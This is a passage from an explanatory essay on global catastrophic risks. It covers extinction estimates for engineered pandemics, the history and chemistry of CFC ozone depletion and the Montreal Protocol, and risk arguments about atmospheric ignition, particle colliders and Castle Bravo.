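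Few have therefore had both the skill to make advanced biological weapons and the desire to cause mass death. The states that had the skill wanted to survive, and the small groups that wanted mass death lacked it. The most likely exception is someone who works in a laboratory that handles pathogens, because they already have the training and access. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that scientists have used pathogens from their own laboratories to do harm.

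The gap could close as biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier to use. The danger grows with the number of people able to cause a disaster, even if very few would want to, as with the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagines. Skilled people may be less willing than others to cause one, since long training takes patience and puts them under the scrutiny of colleagues. AI systems that help with biology could shorten that training.

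Cheaper biotechnology also helps defenders detect diseases and develop vaccines sooner. The argument from falling costs is a forecast, and the low death toll from bioterrorism so far neither confirms nor refutes it, because the technology was harder to use in the past.

### Could any disease kill everyone?

A disease could kill most of humanity and still leave it far from extinct. After Europeans reached North America, the Western Abenaki lost 98 per cent of their population, one of the worst collapses that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite. Several new diseases had arrived together, and the Abenaki had no immunity to them. If the same share of today's 8 billion people died, about 160 million would remain.

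ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infectious disease contributed to 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. These species were mostly amphibians. The only mammal that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention is a rat that lived on a single island, whereas humans are spread far more widely.

To kill everyone, a disease would have to reach every isolated group. The 1918 influenza spread to nearly every human community, but American Samoa kept it out with a strict quarantine. An island with a few weeks' warning could do the same today, though it would need to manage without imported food and fuel.

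Some people would probably also survive infection because of rare genetic resistance. If one person in a thousand had it, 8 million people would survive. But they would be scattered, and many might die later for lack of food or clean water.

Another obstacle is the trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads. The average number of people each patient infects equals the number infected per day times the number of days the patient is infectious. If each patient infects 0.3 people a day for ten days, the average is three, and the outbreak grows. If the disease kills patients in two days, the average drops to 0.6, and the outbreak dies out. Evolution should therefore tend to work against the deadliest strains.

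We have good reasons to doubt that this trade-off would protect us. It is weak when death comes long after infection. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but it takes years, during which people can pass it on. A new disease could also do enormous damage before it evolved to be less lethal. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that it is no "law of nature" that a virus becomes less lethal as it becomes more transmissible, and mention an experiment on ferrets in which it did not.

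Millett and Snyder-Beattie think that natural evolution is unlikely to produce a disease with the worst possible combination of lethality, contagiousness and global reach. No existing disease has this combination, though some come close to the maximum for one of these properties. They worry that people might one day combine the properties on purpose.

ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises two scenarios that Gopal and colleagues published in 2023. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more pandemics spread so fast that supplies of food, water and power fail and law enforcement breaks down. Many people would then die without catching the disease. In the "stealth" scenario, a disease spreads to most of humanity before it causes symptoms, so governments do not know to respond and islands have no reason to close their ports. Gopal and colleagues think both would most likely begin with the accidental or deliberate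 release of a pathogen that humans had modified.

Both scenarios end in the collapse of civilisation, but not necessarily in extinction. In the stealth scenario, people get no early warning, but those with no outside contact or with natural resistance could still survive. Extinction would be more plausible if several diseases struck together or if something also destroyed the food supply. A group of scientists has also warned about mirror bacteria, synthetic microbes that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise.

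### Putting a number on extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from engineered disease and biological weapons in several ways. The first row of the table gives a survey result of 2 per cent by 2100 as a yearly figure, assuming the risk stays constant.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| Informal survey at a conference on catastrophic risk, 2008 | About 1 in 4,600 |
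| Accidents and misuse in research on potential pandemic pathogens | Between 1 in 63 million and 1 in 1.3 million |
| Terrorism with biological weapons | About 1 in 700,000 |
| War with biological weapons | About 1 in 2 million |

To estimate the risk from research, they began with a detailed study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident would cause a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that three quarters of the work happens in other countries. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or another existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

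The estimate for terrorism is based on a pattern in past attacks. The chance that an attack kills more than *n* people is roughly *n*^(−0.5), so a death toll ten times higher is about a third as likely. For 5 billion deaths, the formula gives a chance of about 14 in a million per attack. The estimate also assumes one attack a year and a one in ten chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction. The estimate for war uses a similar formula.

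The survey figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest estimate from research accidents. The respondents were guessing, and the organisers had not tested how well they judged probabilities. The terrorism formula assumes that the pattern in recorded biological attacks, the deadliest of which killed five people, continues up to 5 billion deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that the true risk could differ from their figures by many orders of magnitude, because models based on past attacks leave out the cheaper and more powerful biotechnology that worries them most.

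## How dangerous was the loss of the ozone layer?

The engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were trying to make refrigerators safer, whereas the people who built nuclear weapons and altered influenza viruses knew that these could kill. In the 1920s, most refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928, a team led by Thomas Midgley at General Motors began looking for a coolant that was not toxic or flammable, and settled on a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

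He was right that CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. They hardly react with anything at ground level, and manufacturers soon also used them in aerosol sprays, air conditioners, foams and cleaning fluids. By the early 1970s, manufacturers were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two most common kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12. Nearly all of it eventually ended up in the air.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

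Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere. At ground-level pressure, the whole ozone layer would be only about 3 millimetres thick. Scientists measure it in Dobson units, with 100 units to the millimetre, so a normal reading is around 300. Where the layer thins, more of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA reaches the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and can harm crops.

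Sunlight constantly makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules. Natural reactions turn ozone back into oxygen at the same rate, so the amount stays roughly steady. A chemical that speeds up the breakdown of ozone thins the layer, but the layer builds up again once the chemical has gone.

Most gases that people release never reach the stratosphere, because they dissolve in rain or react with something else first. CFCs do neither. Their molecules are more than four times as heavy as the average molecule of air, but winds mix the lower atmosphere so thoroughly that the weight makes no difference. After several years, some of them drift high enough for strong ultraviolet light to break off a chlorine atom. The atom then takes part in two reactions:

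Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. Each round also uses up a free oxygen atom that could have formed new ozone.

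The cycle ends for good only when the chlorine leaves the stratosphere. If the chance of this in each round is *p*, a chlorine atom completes 1/*p* rounds on average. The usual estimate is that one atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules, so *p* is about 1 in 100,000. Chlorine could therefore do serious damage even though it never exceeded 4 parts per billion of stratospheric air.

A chlorine atom spends most of its time bound in hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, two compounds that do not destroy ozone. Chemists in the 1970s knew about hydrogen chloride and soon learned about chlorine nitrate, but they did not know what could release the chlorine from both at once.

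### From a curiosity to a warning

In 1971 and 1972, the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues measured the air from a research ship sailing between Britain and Antarctica. Lovelock had invented a detector sensitive enough to find a few parts of a chemical in a trillion parts of air. It picked up CFC-11 in every sample, and the total in the atmosphere roughly matched all that industry had ever made. Lovelock thought the gas would be useful for tracing winds, and he wrote in his 1973 paper that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

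Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, asked where the gas would end up. They found nothing in the lower atmosphere, the soil or the oceans that would remove much of it. Only sunlight in the stratosphere would break it down, releasing chlorine. They published this argument in *Nature* in June 1974, and soon estimated that continued production at the 1972 rate would eventually destroy around 7 to 13 per cent of the ozone layer.

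They had some help from research on threats unrelated to refrigerators. Paul Crutzen, who later helped to discover nuclear winter, had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone in a similar cycle. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out the chlorine cycle while studying exhaust from the planned space shuttle.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, replied that the theory was unproven. It promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a danger to health. Defenders of the industry also argued that volcanoes and sea salt released far more chlorine than CFCs did. But rain washes most of this chlorine out of the air before it reaches the stratosphere. In 1976, instruments on a balloon detected chlorine monoxide at the heights where Molina and Rowland's theory predicted it. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol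 sprays in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but other uses continued to grow.

The complaint that the science was unsettled had some merit. The US National Academy of Sciences predicted in 1979 that about 16 per cent of the ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 its prediction had fallen to only 2 to 4 per cent, because laboratories kept revising their measurements of how fast the reactions happened. Anyone following these estimates in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that the danger was shrinking.

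### The hole that nobody predicted

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a much larger loss. Their station at Halley Bay had been measuring ozone since the 1950s. The October average there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200 by 1984. About a third of the ozone was disappearing every spring, even though almost nobody in Antarctica used CFCs.

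NASA's software marked any ozone reading below 180 units from the Nimbus-7 satellite as a probable error, since nobody had ever seen ozone that low. It kept the data, contrary to a popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software threw the low readings away. In 1984, NASA scientists noticed a cluster of marked readings over Antarctica from the previous October. They checked them against a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone, but the ground readings turned out to be wrong. The scientists were preparing to present their findings at a conference when Farman's paper appeared. Their satellite maps then showed that the hole covered an area the size of Antarctica.

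Expectations therefore delayed the discovery but did not prevent it. Farman also doubted his readings, and spent several seasons ruling out a fault in his ageing instrument. A long series of readings from one place, which had seemed rather dull scientifically, finally persuaded him that the loss was real.

The predictions had failed because the models included only reactions between gases. The stratosphere is usually too dry for clouds, but in winter a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over Antarctica. It cools below about −78°C, and thin clouds form out of water and nitric acid. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two compounds that had kept the chlorine harmless react with each other:

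HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms, which start destroying ozone. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at this height, so the second reaction of the ordinary cycle is slow. Instead, chlorine monoxide molecules join in pairs, and sunlight breaks up the pairs, which frees the chlorine. Within weeks, this can remove almost all the ozone from a layer several kilometres thick.

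Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986. A year later, measurements from research aircraft flown into the hole showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemicals, but no one had foreseen where or how fast the worst damage would occur.

### If industry had chosen bromine

In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Crutzen asked what would have happened if chemical companies had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine takes part in the same kind of cycle as chlorine, but atom for atom it destroys roughly 60 to 100 times as much ozone, mainly because the compounds that lock up bromine are much less stable than their chlorine equivalents. Sunlight soon breaks them apart, so more of the bromine is active at any moment, and it does not need polar clouds to release it.

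Crutzen concluded that there would have been an ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s. Chemists then had barely worked out how chlorine attacks ozone and lacked the instruments to measure the responsible compounds in the stratosphere, so people might have seen the damage years before anyone could explain it. He thought humanity had been "extremely lucky", because nobody before 1974 had considered what chlorine or bromine would do to ozone.

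Bromine is much scarcer than chlorine and costs more, so manufacturers were more likely to choose chlorine for a cheap coolant. Bromine compounds also tend to break down lower in the atmosphere, so some of the bromine would not have reached the ozone layer. But industry did make bromine compounds called halons for fire extinguishers, and some last for decades in the air. If bromine is 60 times as destructive, a sixtieth of the quantity would do the same damage. Nobody was thinking about ozone when they chose between the two, so it was a coincidence that bromine's price protected the ozone layer.

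### A world without controls

Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated the atmosphere in a world that never restricted CFCs and similar chemicals (*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, 2009). They assumed that production of these chemicals would grow by 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years.

| Year | What happens in the simulation |
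|---|---|
| 2020 | The world has lost 17 per cent of its ozone compared with 1980 |
| 2053 to 2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses almost to nothing |
| 2060 | Sunburning ultraviolet light in the northern mid-latitudes in summer has more than doubled |
| 2065 | The world has lost 67 per cent of its ozone |

A loss of 67 per cent would leave a world average of about 100 Dobson units. The lowest reading at the South Pole during the 2026 ozone hole was 105, according to NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere. Ozone over the tropics collapses suddenly because the air there becomes cold enough for the same cloud chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica. According to NASA's summary of the study, fair-skinned people in Washington would burn in about five minutes in 2065.

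In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), Paul Young and his colleagues examined how losing the ozone layer would affect plants. Ultraviolet light slows the growth of many plants, so forests and soils would take in less carbon dioxide. By the end of this century, they would hold between 325 and 690 billion tonnes less carbon than in a world where CFCs were controlled. The extra carbon dioxide in the air would add 0.5 to 1°C of warming. Young and his colleagues estimated that the CFCs themselves would add about 1.7°C as greenhouse gases. Together, these would make the world about 2.5°C warmer, on top of the warming from fossil fuels.

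The figures for plants are less certain than the chemistry. Experiments have seldom exposed plants to such large increases in ultraviolet light, and species differ widely in their tolerance of it. This is much of the reason the range is so wide, and the true effect could lie outside it.

### Would people have died out?

Ultraviolet light is unlikely to kill all of humanity, because people can go indoors. Clothing, roofs and ordinary window glass block most of the harmful part. Skin cancer usually takes decades to develop, so most people who get it have already finished having children. Doubling the summer ultraviolet level in southern Europe would bring it close to what people in the high Andes already live with, but levels in the tropics after 2058 would be higher than any humans have experienced.

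The death toll could nevertheless have passed 10 million, the lower threshold for a global catastrophe. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that controls on these chemicals will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Even if the death rate elsewhere were a quarter of the American one, because darker skin gives more protection, the world total would be about 16 million. Unlike deaths from a war or a pandemic, these would be spread over two centuries.

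Ozone loss could have killed a tenth of humanity only by damaging the food supply. Poor harvests and rapid warming could have reinforced each other, and plankton, the base of the ocean's food chain, is also sensitive to ultraviolet light. But neither simulation calculates harvests or deaths, so we have no equivalent of the famine estimates for nuclear war. Farmers would also have had decades to change crops, unlike survivors of a nuclear war. A catastrophe on this scale seems possible if the world had never acted, but nobody has shown that it was likely, and extinction is much less plausible.

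It also seems unlikely that people would have kept increasing production until 2065 as the damage worsened. The simulations show how much harm the chemicals could do, but they overstate what the treaty alone prevented, because even without the treaty, governments would probably have acted eventually.

If governments had waited for unmistakable harm before acting, most of that harm would still have lasted for the rest of their voters' lives, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long. CFC-12 has an average lifetime there of about 100 years. If all emissions stopped, the share remaining after *t* years would be e^(−t/100), or about 61 per cent after 50 years.

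### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica and before scientists had established the cause of the hole. CFCs had stopped being a latent risk in 1974, but they then became a commons risk, which would have persisted if each country had waited for the others to give them up.

The first version of the treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of three halons. If governments had stopped there, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. But the treaty allowed them to tighten the limits as the evidence improved. These adjustments bind every member without a new round of ratification, which can take years, although adding a new chemical still requires a formal amendment. In 1990, the members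 agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

Members also agreed not to trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out could not profit by supplying members, and it risked losing its own supplies. Joining therefore became more attractive as membership grew, and every country eventually ratified the treaty.

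Poorer countries had used few CFCs and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. The treaty gave them ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990, its members added a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for new equipment and training.

The treaty was easier to accept because industry could find substitutes. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and several could expect to sell the replacements. DuPont supported international limits from 1986, a year before the treaty. Aerosol makers could switch to other gases, and electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or redesign them to need no cleaning.

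The first replacements, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still damaged ozone, though much less. Their successors, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to reduce HFCs, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, reports that the treaty's original measures may avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

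### Has the ozone layer recovered?

The treaty has now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that supports the treaty. The gases already in the air are disappearing much more slowly than production did. Since about 2000, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

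Every four years, WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer. The 2022 edition gives these dates for ozone to return to 1980 levels if current policies continue.

| Region | Expected recovery |
|---|---|
| Antarctic | Around 2066 |
| Arctic | 2045 |
| Rest of the world | 2040 |

NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year. Press reports that autumn already gave a slightly later recovery date for the Antarctic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) says researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

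The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and averaged 25 million square kilometres during its peak weeks.

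The chemicals cannot have changed that much in twelve months. NOAA attributes the large hole to an unusually wide polar vortex, which created a larger area of very cold air. Newman estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. The hole has also been forming later in the season, which he sees as a sign of recovery.

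### Cheating, loopholes and blind spots

In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that CFC-11 was declining only half as fast as before 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although every country had reported that it no longer produced the gas. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that about half of the increase came from eastern China, where investigators found foam factories using the gas illegally. After the Chinese authorities acted, emissions fell back by 2019, soon enough to avoid a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

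Scientists could trace those emissions because their instruments happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world have no monitoring stations. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments failed to agree on how to set up more, or on new measures against illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they also discussed a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas.

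The same meeting agreed on 695 million dollars for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that the fund needed between 1.23 and 1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate. The Secretariat describes the agreed sum as adequate. Much of the money is for reducing HFCs, so a shortfall would probably harm the climate more than the ozone layer.

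Factories can still legally use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other products, and this exemption may now matter more than cheating. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that governments allowed it on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. At that rate, a million tonnes of feedstock would release 5,000 tonnes, but at 3 per cent it would release 30,000 tonnes, more than twice the illegal increase in CFC-11. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade.

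Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilised soil, also destroys ozone, and the treaty does not control it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that at talks in July 2026, a proposal merely to ask the treaty's experts for more information about the gas caused a heated argument. Opponents said the gas was outside the treaty's scope. Nitrous oxide would also be much harder to restrict than CFCs, because farmers all over the world would have to change how they grow food.

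Rockets are a newer source of damage, according to Stanley's *Rocket launches and reentries harm Earth's ozone layer* (2026). Some solid-fuel rockets release chlorine directly into the stratosphere, and many others leave soot there. Laura Revell and her colleagues (2025) modelled about 2,000 launches a year by 2030, roughly eight times the number in 2024. In their model, the world would lose about 0.3 per cent of its ozone, and Antarctica up to about 4 per cent in spring. This is far less than CFCs destroyed at their worst, but it would slow the ozone layer's recovery. Engineers could avoid most of the chlorine by choosing other fuels.

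The effect of satellites burning up on re-entry is harder to predict. A 250-kilogram satellite may leave about 30 kilograms of aluminium oxide particles, which could take decades to sink into the ozone layer. Aluminium oxide can help chlorine compounds react, much as polar clouds do, but nobody knows how strong this effect will be after the particles have spent years in the upper atmosphere. In 2023, researchers reported that about a tenth of the larger sulphuric acid particles they had sampled in the stratosphere already contained metals from spacecraft. Companies plan to launch tens of thousands more satellites, and the Montreal Protocol does not limit the particles they leave when they burn up.

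## What other harms could we cause without knowing it?

Industry made CFCs for more than forty years before anyone realised they could destroy ozone. With some other technologies, people looked for hidden dangers before acting. In one case, scientists warned about something that nobody will be able to build for perhaps another decade. An early warning leaves more choices open, but it has to rely on theory because nothing has gone wrong yet.

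### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they react with each other. If the reaction in each patch of air made the next patch hot enough to react, it would keep spreading.

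The physicists compared how fast nuclear reactions would add energy to the hot air with how fast its electrons would lose energy as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three Manhattan Project scientists concluded that the losses would always be larger. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far bigger than any then under consideration could produce them.

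Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the scientists deliberately assumed a high value to avoid underestimating the danger. They also checked reactions with hydrogen, in case a bomb filled the air with steam from the ocean. They recommended more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said in a later interview that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), who cites the interview in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the scientists' analysis that could produce such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and said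 it was far too large.

If Compton meant what he said, he was willing to accept a considerable risk on other people's behalf. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Nobody had agreed beforehand how much risk would be too much, and Kent found this was still true half a century later.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

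In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared it could destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways a particle collision might cause disaster. It might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or it might make a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

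They dismissed the risk of a black hole because gravity in the collisions would be about 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force. To assess the danger to empty space, they relied on cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding throughout the universe for billions of years. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains, these collisions resemble those in an accelerator, so the survival of the Moon and other objects is evidence that accelerators are safe. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹, which puts the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

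Strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, were harder to rule out. One would be dangerous only if strange matter was stable, the lumps lasted long enough, a collision could make one, and it had a negative charge. A positive strangelet would surround itself with electrons and behave like an ordinary atom. A negative one would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely.

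They also used the Moon as a test. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may break apart. In a collider, the nuclei meet head-on, and what they create can be almost at rest.

To allow for this, Jaffe and colleagues counted only one lunar collision in a million, which left 10²² effective tests. None had destroyed the Moon, so the chance per collision should be below about 1 in 10²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Other assumptions gave much weaker limits. The last column of the table shows each limit multiplied by 6 billion people.

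| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | Not applicable |
| Rate at which stars explode | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

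Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) derived the limit from exploding stars in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. They reasoned that dangerous strangelets formed in space would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and that astronomers would see the explosions. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might decay before it reached a star but still last long enough to do damage on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk, and said that their case depended mainly on theory.

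Kent mainly objected to how physicists had presented these limits. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had described limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues had claimed that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But if the true risk were as high as their limit, running it for that long would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

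Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions after Kent criticised them, but Kent says the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version. He calculated that, under the standards used for radiation hazards, the yearly risk should be no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵, even if future generations were ignored.

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower or zero. Kent showed that the evidence from the Moon and stars was not enough by itself to justify the experiment. He did not assess the theoretical arguments, which most physicists find convincing.

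### Castle Bravo

Experts can make serious mistakes about dangerous experiments. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 yielded far more than its designers had calculated. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel.

In the explosion, fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7. This produced extra tritium, a form of hydrogen that takes part in fusion, and made the blast much larger. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

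The scientists who studied atmospheric ignition had guarded against a similar mistake. They did not know how readily nitrogen would react, so they assumed a very high rate. The designers of Castle Bravo overlooked a reaction, which in effect meant assuming that its rate was zero. Cautious assumptions protect against errors in the quantities that scientists include, but not against leaving out a process.

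### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is right. They write the full probability as:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the risk according to the argument, and P(X|not A) is the risk if the argument has a serious flaw.

Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total is then:

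(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the scientists have made a mistake.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw partly from how often journals retract papers. For biomedical research, the recorded rate is about 6 in 100,000. One statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues also looked at hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. The argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3 per cent.

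It is hard to defend any of these figures as the right one for a particular physics argument. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and extra reviewers may catch more of them. But many flawed papers are never retracted. Even when an argument contains a mistake, its conclusion may still be right.

It is even harder to justify a figure for the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In the example, Ord and colleagues assume 1 in 1,000, but they admit that for a real collider we have very little idea what it should be. There are no similar cases to count. Yet the result depends heavily on this number. If it were 1 in a million instead, the total risk would be about 2 in a billion, only twice the calculated figure.

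A sensible way to choose this figure is to ask how plausible the danger would be without the safety argument. If physicists found an error in the calculation about the Moon, they would have no new reason to believe in dangerous strangelets, and they would still have theoretical reasons to doubt that such things exist. Anyone who uses a figure as high as 1 in 1,000 therefore needs to justify it separately.

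Some critics worry that the formula could justify banning anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for the pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. With the collider, somebody had at least described a possible mechanism.

The safety argument for RHIC also had an important flaw. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that physicists had ignored survivorship bias when they treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. After correcting for it, they still concluded that the yearly risk was below 1 in a trillion.

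Using several independent arguments can reduce the danger that a flaw in one of them leads to a wrong conclusion. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started near Geneva, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano considered whether it could make a dangerous black hole. According to several theories, such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If it was stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

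Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. We can learn little about the total risk from a number that small, because the chance of a flaw in the reasoning must be far larger.

Ord and colleagues use the LHC to show how demanding their test is. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the risk of it killing all 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought this needed more work before the machine started. The LHC has since run for years without harm, though survivorship bias weakens that evidence too.

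### Harms recognised after wide use

In 1921, before it introduced CFCs, Thomas Midgley's team discovered that a lead compound made petrol burn more smoothly. Doctors knew that lead was poisonous, and several workers who made the additive died in 1924. But drivers used leaded petrol for most of the century, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Researchers took decades to establish that amounts of lead too small to make people visibly ill could damage children's brains.

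The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of hazards that governments were often slow to control, includes a chapter on leaded petrol. Ignorance is only part of the explanation, because people had clear warnings about high doses of lead but assumed that low doses were safe. The damage was worldwide but did not threaten humanity's survival.

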